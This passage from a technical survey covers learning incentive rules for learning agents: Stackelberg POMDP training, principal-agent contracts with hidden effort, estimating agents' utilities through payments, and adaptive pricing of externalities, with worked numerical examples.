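*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of this procedure, which Gianluca Brero and colleagues introduced in 2021. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the decision-maker sees only part of the state. Here the decision-maker is the leader, and the part it cannot see includes the followers' learning.

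Each training episode has two phases. In the response phase, the followers' learning algorithm repeatedly queries the leader's rule. Each query describes a situation, such as an agent sending a seventh request, and the answer is what the leader would do. The algorithm uses the answers to update the followers, and the leader receives no reward. In the reward phase, the followers stop learning and the leader plays one new game against them. Its reward in that game is its score for the episode.

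Write $\pi$ for the leader's rule, $R$ for the leader's reward, and $\mathcal{B}(\cdot\mid\pi)$ for the distribution of follower behaviour $\sigma$ that the learning algorithm produces when it faces $\pi$. The leader wants to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim \mathcal{B}(\cdot\mid\pi)}\left[\sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that every rule has the same expected score in the two-phase problem as in this one, so the same rule is best in both. The followers can use almost any algorithm that learns about the rule only through queries, and it doesn't have to reach an equilibrium.

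The proof requires the leader to give the same answer to the same query in both phases. Otherwise it could promise one thing and do another. Gerstgrasser and colleagues demonstrated this in a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. When the leader could tell which phase it was in, its answers led the follower to cooperate, and then the leader defected. It scored 0 per round, compared with $-0.8$ for a leader that couldn't tell the phases apart. The higher score wouldn't carry over outside the simulation, because agents there would respond to the defection.

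The leader's score leaves out the response phase because a good rule can score badly while followers are still adapting. In another test, two players each chose A or B and gained only if they matched. If both chose A, the leader got 2 and the follower got 0.001; if both chose B, the leader got 1 and the follower got 2. When the leader always chooses A, the follower eventually does too, but it learns slowly because it gains so little. Leaders scored only on the final game got 2 in all 25 runs. When the score included the response phase, only 5 of 25 did, and none did when the leader also lost 5 for each mismatch. Including that phase is reasonable for an operator that cares about service while its customers adjust, but it may lead to a different rule.

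The leader earns nothing in the response phase, but its training must still account for the answers it gives there. Suppose the leader plays 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the follower samples the leader's rule once and copies the answer. If the leader plays $a$ and the follower plays $b$, the leader gets $2b-a$. Its expected payoff is $2p-p=p$, so it should always play 1. But if training counts only the leader's own move, playing 1 appears to reduce the payoff by 1, because the gain of 2 through the follower is left out. Starting from $p=0.5$, this training lowered the average payoff to 0.01, while training that also counted the sampled answer raised it to 0.99. Payments work the same way, since the leader bears their cost directly and benefits only through the agents' response.

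The theorem identifies the best rule, but only experiments address whether training will find it. In one experiment, a seller offers a single item to two buyers in turn, at prices it chooses. Before the offers, each buyer can send one of two messages, and the buyers use Multiplicative Weights to learn which to send. The first buyer values the item at 1 with probability 0.2 and at 0.2 otherwise. The second values it at 0 or 0.4 with equal probability.

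If the item always went to whoever valued it most, its average value to the recipient would be 0.44. The best procedure without messages achieves 0.38, while all 25 trained rules reached 0.44. When each buyer could have any of six values, training still beat the best procedure without messages (0.684 versus 0.650), but no run reached the maximum of 0.694.

### Stand-ins that take the rule as input

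Retraining the followers for every candidate rule is slow. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) instead trains one follower in advance against many random rules. The follower receives the leader's answers to a fixed list of queries as an extra input. These answers describe the current rule, so the follower can learn to respond to whichever rule it faces. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where players remember one round, three queries are enough to cover what the leader does in the first round, after the other player has cooperated, and after it has defected.

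On 12 repeated two-player games, this method converged in about 50,000 steps, including the follower's own training. A version that retrained the follower each time needed at least 500,000 steps, and in most of the harder games it was still far from the best score after 2 million. An older method that reached similar final scores used 1.28 billion steps.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that without queries, standard reinforcement learning can fail to find the leader's best rule when the follower responds perfectly from its first move. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader's threat to retaliate keeps the follower cooperating. The leader therefore never has to retaliate, and it gets no evidence during training that the threat is useful. It encounters defection only by accident or while using a worse rule, and that experience can teach it to drop the threat. Queries solve the problem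 by making the leader choose a response to defection even if none occurs.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues later used a follower of this kind in a trading game built on the arcade game *Space Invaders*. A seller receives five bullets, one at a time, and can fire each one or sell it to a buyer, who gets ten times as much as the seller for hitting an alien. The average price was 0.66 when the seller was the leader and 0.24 when the buyer was. The method handles one follower at a time, and extending it to several followers that affect one another remains future work.

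### Paying for results when effort is hidden

An operator often sees what an agent achieved but not how hard it tried. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) studies a leader in this position. At each step, the leader offers a contract that lists a payment for each possible outcome. The agent then chooses an action that the leader can't see. The action determines the probability of each outcome, and the outcome determines the next state. Payments can't be negative, so the leader can't fine the agent for failure.

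One of their examples amounts to a job with two stages. At each stage the agent can work carefully, which costs it 0.8 and succeeds with probability 0.9, or carelessly, which costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.1. A success is worth $14/9$, or about 1.56, to the leader. If the leader pays $b$ for a success, careful work is at least as good for the agent when

$$0.9b - 0.8 \ge 0.1b,$$

which means $b\ge 1$. At $b=1$ the leader keeps 0.56 from each success and averages 0.5 per stage, or 1 in total.

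The leader could do slightly better by threatening to pay nothing at the second stage if the first stage fails. Success at the first stage would then also give the agent access to a paid second stage, which is worth 0.1 to it, so the leader could cut the first payment to 0.9 and raise its own total to 1.04. But if the first stage does fail, carrying out the threat means giving up the 0.5 the leader could have earned at the second.

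Ivanov and colleagues rule out such threats by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the leader's contract is the best one available from every state onward. In this example, that is the solution worth 1. The leader earns less than in the Stackelberg equilibrium but doesn't have to convince the agent that the leader would act against its own interest. Requiring this equilibrium also protects an agent that tried hard and was unlucky.

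The algorithm starts with any rule, such as one that never pays. It finds the agent's best response to that rule, including how the agent would react to any other contract the leader might offer now. It then finds the leader's best contracts against that agent and repeats. The first round gets the last stage right, because nothing later can affect it, and each further round gets the stage before it right. For a job with $T$ stages, the algorithm reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most $T+1$ rounds. If the leader can observe actions directly and starts by paying nothing, one round is enough and the result is also a Stackelberg equilibrium.

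This procedure trains the leader against an agent that responds perfectly. Gerstgrasser and Parkes showed that such training can fail, but it works here because the solution contains no threats that the leader would have to learn to carry out.

For larger problems, Ivanov and colleagues use neural networks to estimate how much each action is worth to the leader and to the agent. For each action, a linear program finds the cheapest contract that makes the agent willing to take it. This step uses the agent's own estimates, which a designer can read from a stand-in but not from another company's agent.

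In tests of the trained rule on randomly generated projects with 1,023 possible states, an agent that responded perfectly replaced the stand-in. The leader earned within about 2% of the maximum, even though it aimed for the right action in only about 90% of states. The small loss is surprising, because the cheapest contract leaves the agent indifferent between actions, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one.

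### Two agents in a social dilemma

With several agents, Ivanov and colleagues also require that following the leader's recommendation be best for each agent whatever the others do. This need not be expensive. In the retry example, the leader can promise each agent slightly more than 1 for waiting if the other retries. Waiting is then always the better choice, so both agents wait and the leader never has to pay.

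The main experiment used the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect coins on a seven-by-seven grid for 50 steps. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other's. Both would earn more if each left the other's coins alone, but agents that learn to maximise only their own earnings take any coin they can reach. At every step, the leader recommends a move to each agent and pays those that follow it. The leader aims to maximise the agents' combined earnings and, as a secondary goal, to pay as little as possible.

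Under the trained leader, the stand-in agents together earned as much as fully cooperative agents, and the leader's payments averaged just over 30% of those earnings. Ivanov and colleagues then discarded the stand-ins and trained new agents from scratch under the finished rule. Earnings and payments stayed about the same, and the new agents followed 80% to 90% of the leader's recommendations. A simpler scheme gave agents a fixed share of the combined earnings. With the same total spending, it did much worse because it paid too much in some situations and too little in others.

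On a three-by-three grid, the rule looked equally good in training, and its failure showed only when it was tested with new agents. These agents found ways to earn 5% to 10% more than by following the recommendations, and their combined earnings were no better than under the fixed share. Ivanov and colleagues suspect the cause was a shortcut in the training, which assumed that each agent either always follows the recommendations or always ignores them. Raising the payments by 10% of combined earnings fixed the problem.

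These games are small, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt that training will always work in larger ones. *Stackelberg Learning with Outcome-based Payment* considers a leader that commits to both its own behaviour and payments for outcomes. When the players have different goals, finding the leader's best commitment is computationally intractable in general, so no training method can be both fast and reliable in every such game, however good the stand-ins are.

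When the players share a goal, learning can take an impractical number of observations without payments, but it is efficient with them. This result suggests that payments can help a leader learn even when there is no conflict of interest.

### When the deployed agents differ from the stand-ins

All of these methods fit the rule to agents the designer made. The main experiments give little evidence about how such a rule would work on agents made by other people.

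| Experiment | Agents used in training | Agents used in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Sale with messages, Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Buyers using Multiplicative Weights | Same |
| Repeated games, Gerstgrasser and Parkes | One follower that takes the rule as input | Same |
| Trading game, Gerstgrasser and colleagues | One follower that takes the rule as input | Same, in new games |
| Random projects, Ivanov and colleagues | Approximate best-responder | Exact best-responder with the same rewards |
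| Coin Game, Ivanov and colleagues | Two agents sharing a network | Two newly trained agents with the same rewards |

None of these tests changes the agents' utility function or uses language-model agents. The Coin Game test comes closest to deployment, but its new agents learn by the same general method as the stand-ins. Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn that a trained leader may exploit errors in its simulator and fail when real agents respond differently. They also leave open whether a rule they trained on simulated online sellers would work on sellers that learn by another algorithm.

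An incentive rule can fail just because an agent breaks ties differently than expected. In the two-stage job, a payment of 1 leaves the agent indifferent between careful and careless work, and Ivanov and colleagues assume that it chooses careful work. If it chooses careless work, the leader gets 0.11 instead of 1. A payment of 1.05 removes the tie and still leaves the leader with 0.91. Ivanov and colleagues call such an extra payment a nudge.

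A nudge also protects against small errors about the agent's utility. At a payment of 1.05, the agent will work carefully as long as doing so costs it no more than 0.84. If the real cost is 0.85, the leader is back to about 0.1. Ivanov and colleagues prove that with large enough nudges the leader loses at most

$$2D_0 + \frac{2}{d_{\min}}\sum_t \gamma^t E_t$$

compared with the best it could do. $D_0$ is the total error in the leader's estimates of its own payoffs, and $E_t$ is the error in its estimates of the agent's payoffs from step $t$ onward. $\gamma$ is the discount on later payoffs. $d_{\min}$ measures how clearly outcomes distinguish the action the leader wants from the alternatives, and it is small when careless work often succeeds anyway.

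The theorem concerns errors that arise in training, but the same margins would cover a stand-in with slightly wrong rewards, provided the leader knew how wrong they could be. The margins grow quickly with the length of the job, because an error at every later step can affect the agent's choice now. Suppose the leader observes actions directly, makes no other errors, doesn't discount later payoffs, and may be wrong about the agent's reward by 0.01 at each step. The bound on its loss is 1.1 for a job of 10 steps and 101 for a job of 100. Real losses could be much smaller than these worst-case bounds. But the leader can't learn from training whether to allow for an error of 0.01 or 0.5, because the stand-in always behaves as its builder specified.

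Even with the right utility functions, stand-ins can learn different behavior from the deployed agents if they start from different strategies. In the retry example with a fee of $f$ per retry, waiting is better for an agent if the other retries with a probability below $(1+f)/2$. Suppose the stand-ins begin by retrying half the time, as they would under Multiplicative Weights with equal starting weights. A fee of 0.1 makes waiting slightly better, so both retry less, which makes waiting better still. They end up always waiting, and the leader concludes that 0.1 is enough. But if the deployed agents begin by retrying 90% of the time, retrying is the better choice at any fee below 0.8, so with a fee of 0.1 they would end up always retrying and paying the fee.

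An agent's learning rule also limits what a leader can gain by changing its offers over time. Lin and Chen (2025), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, relate this limit to the agent's swap regret. Swap regret compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by replacing one action with another, such as using method B every time it chose method A.

A leader can't earn more than its Stackelberg payoff in the long run against an agent whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. It might learn to earn more against stand-ins that favour whichever action has the best record, but it could lose the extra profit when it met more careful learners. The two-phase method avoids this problem because the rule stays fixed while the followers learn.

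The designer can reduce all these risks by training on a varied population. If the server's stand-ins have values of $D$ spread between 0.25 and 0.35, the leader learns to make the safe offer of about 0.35. The designer could vary the learning rules, starting habits and tie-breaks in the same way, and reserve some kinds of agent for testing. But this protects only against differences the designer thought to include. To choose a sensible range for $D$, the designer needs evidence from the real agents, such as which payments they have accepted or refused.

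## Learning what agents want by paying them

A leader can find out what an agent wants by changing the payments it offers and watching how the agent responds. Suppose the server agent gains 0.8 from method A and 0.2 from method B, so the difference $D$ is 0.6, and the leader knows only that $D$ lies between 0 and 1. The leader offers 0.5 for using B and the agent refuses, so $D$ is at least 0.5. It then offers 0.75 and the agent accepts, so $D$ is at most 0.75. If the leader keeps offering the midpoint of the remaining range, ten offers in total narrow $D$ to within 0.001.

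This procedure, binary search, relies on the agent judging each offer independently of earlier ones. Agents that learn don't do this, because past payments still affect their choices. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain why binary search fails with such agents and give a different procedure that works for any no-regret learner.

### Why binary search fails

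Suppose the agent uses whichever method has the better record so far, counting payments, which is roughly what Multiplicative Weights does. Because the agent needs time to adjust, the leader keeps each offer in place for 100 rounds and looks only at what the agent is doing by the end.

| Offer for B | Better method at this offer | What the agent does | What the leader concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
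| 0.5 | A, by 0.1 | A throughout | $D$ is above 0.5 |
| 0.75 | B, by 0.15 | A for 67 rounds, then B | $D$ is below 0.75 |
| 0.625 | B, by 0.025 | B throughout | $D$ is below 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | A, by 0.0375 | B throughout | $D$ is below 0.5625 |

The last conclusion is wrong. By the time the leader offers 0.5625, B's record is 7.5 ahead of A's, and 100 rounds erase only half of that lead. The leader has now ruled out the true value, and no later offer will correct the error.

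Waiting longer would help in this case, but the leader doesn't know how much history the agent has accumulated. The no-regret guarantee doesn't determine how long to wait either, because an agent's regret can be negative. Suppose the leader offers 1 for B for 100 rounds and then nothing for the next 100. An agent that switches promptly earns 1.2 per round and then 0.8, or 200 in total. Using A throughout would have earned 160 and using B throughout 140, so the agent's regret is $-40$. If the leader now offers 0.7, B is better by 0.1 per round. But the agent could go on using A for 600 rounds before its regret rose above zero, and the leader would learn nothing from watching it during that time.

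### What payments can reveal

Some facts about an agent's utility never show up in its behaviour. If methods A and B were both worth 5 more to the agent, it would make the same choices under every payment rule. With several agents, the same is true of anything added to an agent's payoff that depends only on what the others do. Write $a_i$ for agent $i$'s action and $a_{-i}$ for everyone else's. The utilities $U_i$ and

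$$\tilde U_i(a_i,a_{-i}) = U_i(a_i,a_{-i}) + W_i(a_{-i})$$

give agent $i$ the same payoff differences between its own actions, whatever the function $W_i$ is. Two games related in this way for every agent are strategically equivalent, and a leader can at best learn which family of equivalent games it is facing.

Zhang and colleagues consider this sufficient for most practical purposes, since equivalent games have the same equilibria. It is enough to predict what agents will do, but it can be misleading about what is good for them. In the retry example, each agent gets 3 if both wait and 1 if both retry. Adding 10 to each agent's payoff whenever the other agent retries keeps the payoff at 3 if both wait but raises it to 11 if both retry. This doesn't change either agent's incentive to wait or retry, so a leader can't tell the two games apart by watching the agents. But the agents are better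 off if both wait in the first game and if both retry in the second, so a leader that wants to choose the better equilibrium for them can't learn which one it is from their behaviour.

Payments do provide a unit of measurement, which weaker tools lack. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a moderator that can only recommend actions and see whether the agents take them. If the agents' choices reveal every alternative they like at least as much as the recommended action, the moderator can learn their payoff differences up to an unknown positive multiple. If the agents just pick their best action, it learns less. Such a moderator could discover that the server agent prefers A, but not whether the preference is worth 0.6 or 0.006. A leader that can only vary its own moves generally can't learn an agent's utilities unless it knows something about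 how the agent learns.

### Lowering the payment on whatever the agent does

Zhang and colleagues' procedure for one agent with $m$ actions has four steps.

1. Offer a payment of 1 for every action.
2. Observe what the agent does. Write $x^t$ for its choice in round $t$, as a list with a 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others (or the probabilities, if the leader can see them).
3. Subtract $\eta x^t$ from the payments, where $\eta=\sqrt{m/T}$ is a small step. Then move to the nearest set of payments that add up to $m$ and all lie between 0 and 2.
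4. After $T$ rounds, average the payments for each action and put a minus sign in front. These are the estimated utilities.

With two methods and 20,000 rounds, $\eta$ is 0.01. Each time the agent uses A, the payment for A falls by 0.005 and the payment for B rises by 0.005, and the reverse happens each time it uses B.

At the start, A is worth $0.8+1=1.8$ to the agent and B is worth $0.2+1=1.2$. An agent that responds immediately uses A for the first 60 rounds, after which the payments are 0.7 for A and 1.3 for B, and both methods are worth 1.5. It then has no reason to prefer either. If it uses one more than the other, the payment for that one drops, so the payments stay close to 0.7 and 1.3. The gap between them is 0.6, which is $D$.

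The agent that chooses by past records switches too late. After 60 rounds A is no longer the better choice, but its record is about 18 ahead, so the agent stays with it for about another 60 rounds. The payment for A drops to about 0.4 before the agent switches to B, then climbs back to about 1.0 before it switches again. These swings slowly widen, so the payment in any single round doesn't reliably show what the agent wants. But the time above 0.7 offsets the time below it, and after 20,000 rounds the average payment for A is within 0.003 of 0.7.

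In this model the agent doesn't see the current payments when it chooses, and it may not know its own utilities at the start. It only has to learn from what it earns, so the leader doesn't need it to read or believe a list of payments.

### Why the payments cancel the agent's preferences

The procedure amounts to a zero-sum game in which the agent tries to maximize its total reward, utility plus payment, and the leader chooses payments to minimize that total.

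To see where this leads, subtract the agent's average utility from each of its utilities, so that they add up to zero. In the example they become 0.3 and $-0.3$. This changes nothing that the leader could have learned. Because the payments add up to $m$, the total rewards $u_a+p_a$ now average exactly 1 across the actions, whatever the leader offers. If one action is worth less than 1, some other action is worth more, and the agent can take that one. The leader therefore can't hold the agent below 1, and can hold it to 1 only by making all actions worth the same. That requires

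$$p_a = 1-u_a ,$$

or 0.7 and 1.3 in the example.

The leader can play this game without knowing $u$. A small increase in the payment for A raises the agent's reward in proportion to how often the agent uses A, which the leader can observe. Step 3 is ordinary gradient descent on the agent's reward.

The proof that the average payments converge takes only two inequalities. Let $\bar p_a$ be the average payment for action $a$, let $R_0$ be the leader's own regret, and suppose the agent's regret is at most $C\sqrt T$. Then for every action,

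$$u_a+\bar p_a \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \langle u+p^t,\,x^t\rangle + \frac{C}{\sqrt T} \;\le\; 1+\frac{R_0}{T}+\frac{C}{\sqrt T}.$$

The left side is what the agent would have averaged by always taking action $a$, and the agent did nearly as well because it has low regret. The other inequality holds because the leader also has low regret and could have kept the agent's payoff at 1 with fixed payments of $1-u$. So no action is worth much more than 1 on average. Since the average across actions is exactly 1, no action can be worth much less than 1 either.

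In the example, the leader's regret is at most 125. If the agent's regret is at most $\sqrt{20{,}000}\approx 141$, each average payment is within 0.0133 of its target, and the leader can be sure that $D$ lies between 0.57 and 0.63.

The same reasoning shows why the agent can't build up the credit that makes binary search fail. Some fixed action always earns at least 1 per round over the whole run, and the leader's payments keep the agent from earning much more than that, so the agent's regret can't fall far below zero.

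This method depends on the agent responding to payments in the long run. Suppose it ignores them and always uses A. The payment for A then falls to 0 and the payment for B rises to 2, which implies that $D$ is 2. The leader would notice the error if utilities are known to lie between 0 and 1, because $D$ could then be at most 1. The error can be harder to notice if the agent responds to payments at half their value, which makes the leader's estimate twice $D$. If $D$ is 0.6, the estimate is an impossible 1.2, but if $D$ is 0.3, the estimate is a plausible 0.6. The leader would be right to use 0.6 for setting further payments, but it would overstate what the agent gains.

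### Several agents

When agents affect one another, the leader has to learn what each one wants for every combination of the others' actions. Zhang and colleagues do this by studying one agent at a time while keeping the others' actions fixed. The leader sends each of the other agents a signal naming an action and pays it 2 for obeying, which is more than it could gain by doing anything else. The agent under study gets a neutral signal, and the leader runs the one-agent procedure on it.

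In the retry example, the payoffs are divided by 3 to lie between 0 and 1. While the leader pays the second agent to retry, the first agent's payments average about 1.17 for waiting and 0.83 for retrying. While the leader pays the second agent to wait, the two averages swap. The leader can conclude that the first agent prefers to do whatever the second does, and that doing the opposite would lower its payoff by a third of a point in either case.

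Two agents with two actions each require four such phases. Ten of these agents require 5,120, because each must face all 512 combinations of the other nine agents' actions.

The signals also split each agent's history into separate parts. Without them, an agent could build up a large negative regret while the leader studied the others, then behave arbitrarily on its own turn and still have low regret overall. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that each agent has low regret for each signal separately. This is a stronger assumption than low overall regret, and they leave open how much a leader could learn from several agents using payments alone.

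Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) take this approach further in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*. They assume that an agent keeps a separate memory for each context the leader puts it in, and starts afresh in a new one. By starting a new context, the leader can return to searches that repeatedly halve the range. Their method needs far fewer rounds when there are many agents. It also works in games with several stages, where the leader sees only the path actually played. But the assumption fails for an agent that keeps one set of notes on everything the operator has done.

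### How many rounds it takes, and what they cost

For one agent, Zhang and colleagues' procedure learns every utility to within $\varepsilon$ in a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{m^3+C^2m^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving the error $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many rounds. With $n$ agents, the bound on the number of rounds is still proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, but it also grows with $M$, the number of combinations of everyone's actions. Adding an agent with two actions doubles $M$. This multiplies Zhang and colleagues' bound by about eight, because that bound grows roughly with the cube of $M$. It roughly doubles Yorulmaz and Başar's bound, which is proportional to $Mn^3/\varepsilon^2$.

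Any procedure for learning the whole game needs many rounds. In each round the leader sees one of $M$ combinations of actions, which conveys at most $\log M$ bits of information, while a description of the whole game takes about $nM\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. For ten agents with two actions each and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the leader needs at least about 2,900 rounds.

The other limit comes from the agents' own imprecision. Over $T$ rounds, an agent whose regret may be as high as $C\sqrt T$ can behave exactly as if its utilities were different by $C/(2\sqrt T)$. No observer could tell the difference, so the leader needs at least

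$$T \ge \frac{C^2}{4\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds, or 2,500 if $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. A leader can't measure an agent's preferences more finely than the agent acts on them. Agents without memory are much cheaper to study: the number of recommendations that Alanqary and colleagues' moderator needs grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

Probing also costs money. In the example, the agent ends up using each method about half the time and collects 0.7 or 1.3, so the leader pays about 1 per round. Learning $D$ over 20,000 rounds therefore costs about 20,000. A leader that skipped the learning could offer 1 for method B every time, which would overpay this agent by 0.4 per round. The overpayments would take 50,000 rounds to add up to the cost of learning $D$.

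Zhang and colleagues show that, in some games, the minimum total payment grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In their example, one agent, if unpaid, takes an action that makes the other agents' choices irrelevant. The leader therefore has to pay that agent to do something else in every round in which the leader wants to learn about the others.

Their model allows only payments to agents, though, and many operators already charge for their services. Such an operator could subtract 1 from both payments in the server example, leaving a surcharge of 0.3 on method A and a discount of 0.3 on method B. An agent that stays a customer would respond the same way, and the surcharges would roughly cover the discounts. The operator would still have to accept the agent using the less convenient method half the time.

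### Actions on a continuous scale

The leader learns much more from an agent that chooses a quantity than from one that chooses between two methods and so answers each offer with only a yes or a no. The earlier agent, for example, would like to send 10 requests a minute and has a cost of $(x-10)^2/2$. If the leader charges 2 per request, the agent sends 8, where the benefit of one more request equals the charge. The leader can therefore read the agent's marginal cost at 8 requests directly from the response, and it is $-2$.

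Suppose the leader guesses that the marginal cost is a straight line, $\theta_0+\theta_1x$. With no charge, the agent sends 10 requests, so $\theta_0+10\theta_1=0$. With a charge of 2, it sends 8, so $\theta_0+8\theta_1=-2$. Solving these equations gives $\theta_0=-10$ and $\theta_1=1$. The leader can then calculate that it must charge $-(\theta_0+6\theta_1)=4$ to get 6 requests, even though it has never seen the agent send 6.

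Vasileiou and colleagues extend this to many agents with noisy data. They write agent $i$'s marginal cost as

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i(x)}{\partial x_i}=\theta_i^{\top}\Phi(x),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ lists all powers and products of the agents' actions up to some degree, and $\theta_i$ contains the weights that the leader has to learn. Up to degree 2, there are 10 weights per agent with three agents and 66 with ten. This is far more manageable than the number of combinations of separate actions.

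If all agents respond with their equilibrium actions, each marginal cost plus the corresponding charge is zero. The leader picks the weights that come closest to this in all the rounds so far, by least squares:

$$\hat\Theta=\arg\min_{\Theta}\sum_{\tau}\left\lVert \Theta\,\Phi(x(\tau))+\hat p(\tau)\right\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\Theta$ contains all the agents' weights and $\hat p(\tau)$ is the recorded charge, which may contain errors. The sum leaves out rounds in which any agent was at the limit of its range. An agent that sends no requests at all might have been just as unwilling at a lower charge, so its response doesn't pin down its marginal cost.

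The leader has to keep experimenting even after it has estimates. If it charged 4 every day, it would see 6 requests every day, and infinitely many lines pass through that one point. Vasileiou and colleagues' leader tracks how much information it has collected and compares this with a threshold that grows as $\sqrt t\,\log t$. Whenever the information falls short, the leader sets charges at random and updates its estimates. Otherwise it sets the charges that are best according to its current estimates. The number of experiments grows at the same rate as the threshold. If the constant of proportionality were 1, about 9% of the first 10,000 rounds would be experiments, but only 1.4% of the first million.

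Under this schedule, the leader experiments in so few rounds that the squared error of the estimates shrinks only as $1/\sqrt t$, so halving the typical error takes 16 times as many rounds. The squared gap between the actual and the best possible social cost, summed over all rounds, grows no faster than $\sqrt t\,\log t$, so its average goes to zero. More frequent experiments would speed up learning but increase this sum.

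Errors in the leader's records average out, but errors in the agents' responses are harder to deal with. If an agent reacts to a charge of 4 as if it were 4.1, the error affects the behaviour that the leader is using to explain the charge, and least squares gives a biased answer. To correct this, Vasileiou and colleagues try each experimental charge three times and combine the responses so that their errors don't reinforce one another, which leaves the rates unchanged.

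In simulations with three agents, both versions matched the predicted rates over ten runs. In another test, with two agents, the leader used the wrong model, fitting polynomials to costs that contained sines and cosines. Its charges came close to the right ones, but further data didn't remove the remaining error.

The rates look better than those for no-regret learners, but they rest on much stronger assumptions. The analysis assumes that agents play their new equilibrium as soon as the charges change, so memory is not a problem. The agents' costs must also satisfy diagonal strict convexity, and Vasileiou and colleagues leave games with several equilibria, such as the retry example, to future work.

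Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, extend the approach to agents that share a changing environment, such as countries that pollute the same air. The leader commits to a schedule of charges for a season, observes what happens and updates its estimates before the next one. It adds random variation to its best estimate and shrinks that variation over time, rather than alternating between experimenting and using what it has learned. The agents' behaviour approaches the social optimum, and taxes and subsidies come close to balancing on average. The leader has to know how the environment responds to the agents' actions, but doesn't need to know what the agents want.

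### Agents that know the leader is learning

An agent, or its owner, may realise that its responses affect future offers. Suppose the server agent with $D=0.6$ turns down an offer of 0.7. It loses 0.1 now, but if the leader concludes that it has to pay 0.8 from then on, the agent gains an extra 0.2 in every later round. If the agent values each round at 90% of the one before, those gains are worth 1.8 today, far more than the 0.1 it gave up. A no-regret learner wouldn't keep bluffing like this, because turning down good offers adds to its regret, but a company that negotiates prices for a living might.

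*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) deals with an agent of this kind. In each round the agent has private information, such as how urgent its job is, and reports it to the leader, truthfully or not. The leader sees the report and its own reward, but not the agent's action. The leader's main defence is to wait before using what it has learned. In the example, if a refusal affected offers only after 50 rounds, the agent would gain 0.01 from the bluff and still lose 0.1. An agent facing such a delay does best by responding almost honestly.

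The leader can then go back to something like binary search. For each kind of private information, it repeatedly narrows down the direction of the agent's reward function, and it allows for the remaining error when it picks its policy. Its total loss compared with the best policy grows only as about $\sqrt T$. But this defence depends on the agent being impatient. If the agent valued each round at 99.9% of the one before, a delay of 50 rounds would reduce the value of the bluff by only about 5%.

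Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, considers an agent whose actions also change the situation it will face later. For each action $a$ in each state $s$, the leader looks for the smallest payment that would make the agent choose it,

$$\tau^*_s(a)=\max_{a'}\bigl(Q(s,a')-Q(s,a)\bigr)_+ ,$$

where $Q$ is the agent's long-run value for an action and the plus sign means that negative amounts count as zero. The leader finds these payments by binary search, keeping each offer in place for a long batch of episodes. Then it treats them as prices at which it can buy any action, and uses reinforcement learning to decide which actions to buy. Helou proves that average welfare approaches the optimum if the agent's regret grows slowly enough compared with the length of a batch.

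The proof may not fully account for memory. Its condition limits the agent's regret over the whole run, not within each batch, so an agent that stayed well under the limit in earlier batches could seemingly still respond misleadingly to a later offer. The simulation doesn't test this because it leaves out the search. In the simulation, an agent either crosses a line of cells quickly, causing pollution, or takes a costly detour that reduces pollution. Helou used the agent's known costs to set a fixed subsidy for the detour, which raised welfare and reduced pollution.

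### Pricing the harm instead

A leader may not need to learn the agents' preferences. Suppose two agents would each like to send 10 requests a minute, with the same private costs as before. If they send $S$ requests between them, the resulting delays cost other customers $S^2/6$, so one more request does $S/3$ of harm. With no charge, $S$ is 20 and one more request does 6.67 of harm. The leader raises the charge part of the way towards this figure. The agents then send fewer requests, which reduces the harm from one more request, and the leader moves the charge towards the new figure. The charge stops changing when it equals this harm, at 4 per request, with each agent sending 6 requests a minute.

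This outcome also minimises the sum of the agents' private costs and the cost of the delays. The leader reached it without using the agents' preferred number of requests, 10. If that number rose to 13 for each agent, the same process would lead to the new optimum, with a charge of 5.2 and each agent making 7.8 requests.

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, analyse this kind of scheme in general. Let $\Phi(x)$ now stand for the total cost to society and $\ell_i(x)$ for agent $i$'s own cost. The leader updates the charges by

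$$p_{k+1}-p_k=\beta_k\,\bigl[e(x_k)-p_k\bigr].$$

Each charge moves a fraction $\beta_k$ of the way towards $e_i=\partial(\Phi-\ell_i)/\partial x_i$. This is the agent's externality, the part of the marginal cost to society that the agent doesn't bear. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the charges can come to rest only at the social optimum. Schemes that follow the slope of the social cost with respect to the charges lack this guarantee, and in a simple two-road example almost all of their resting points are inefficient.

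The agents can learn by any rule that settles at the equilibrium when the charges are fixed, provided the leader changes the charges much more slowly than the agents adapt. Each set of charges must have only one equilibrium. Even then, the charges aren't guaranteed to reach the optimum in every game. For road networks, the proof covers only starting points near the optimal tolls.

In general, the formula for $e_i$ contains the agent's marginal cost at its current behaviour, which an outsider can't see. This term drops out in the example because each agent's private cost depends only on its own requests and the leader counts that cost in full in the total. Only the harm to others remains. On a road network, the leader needs to know only the traffic on each road and how quickly travel time rises with traffic.

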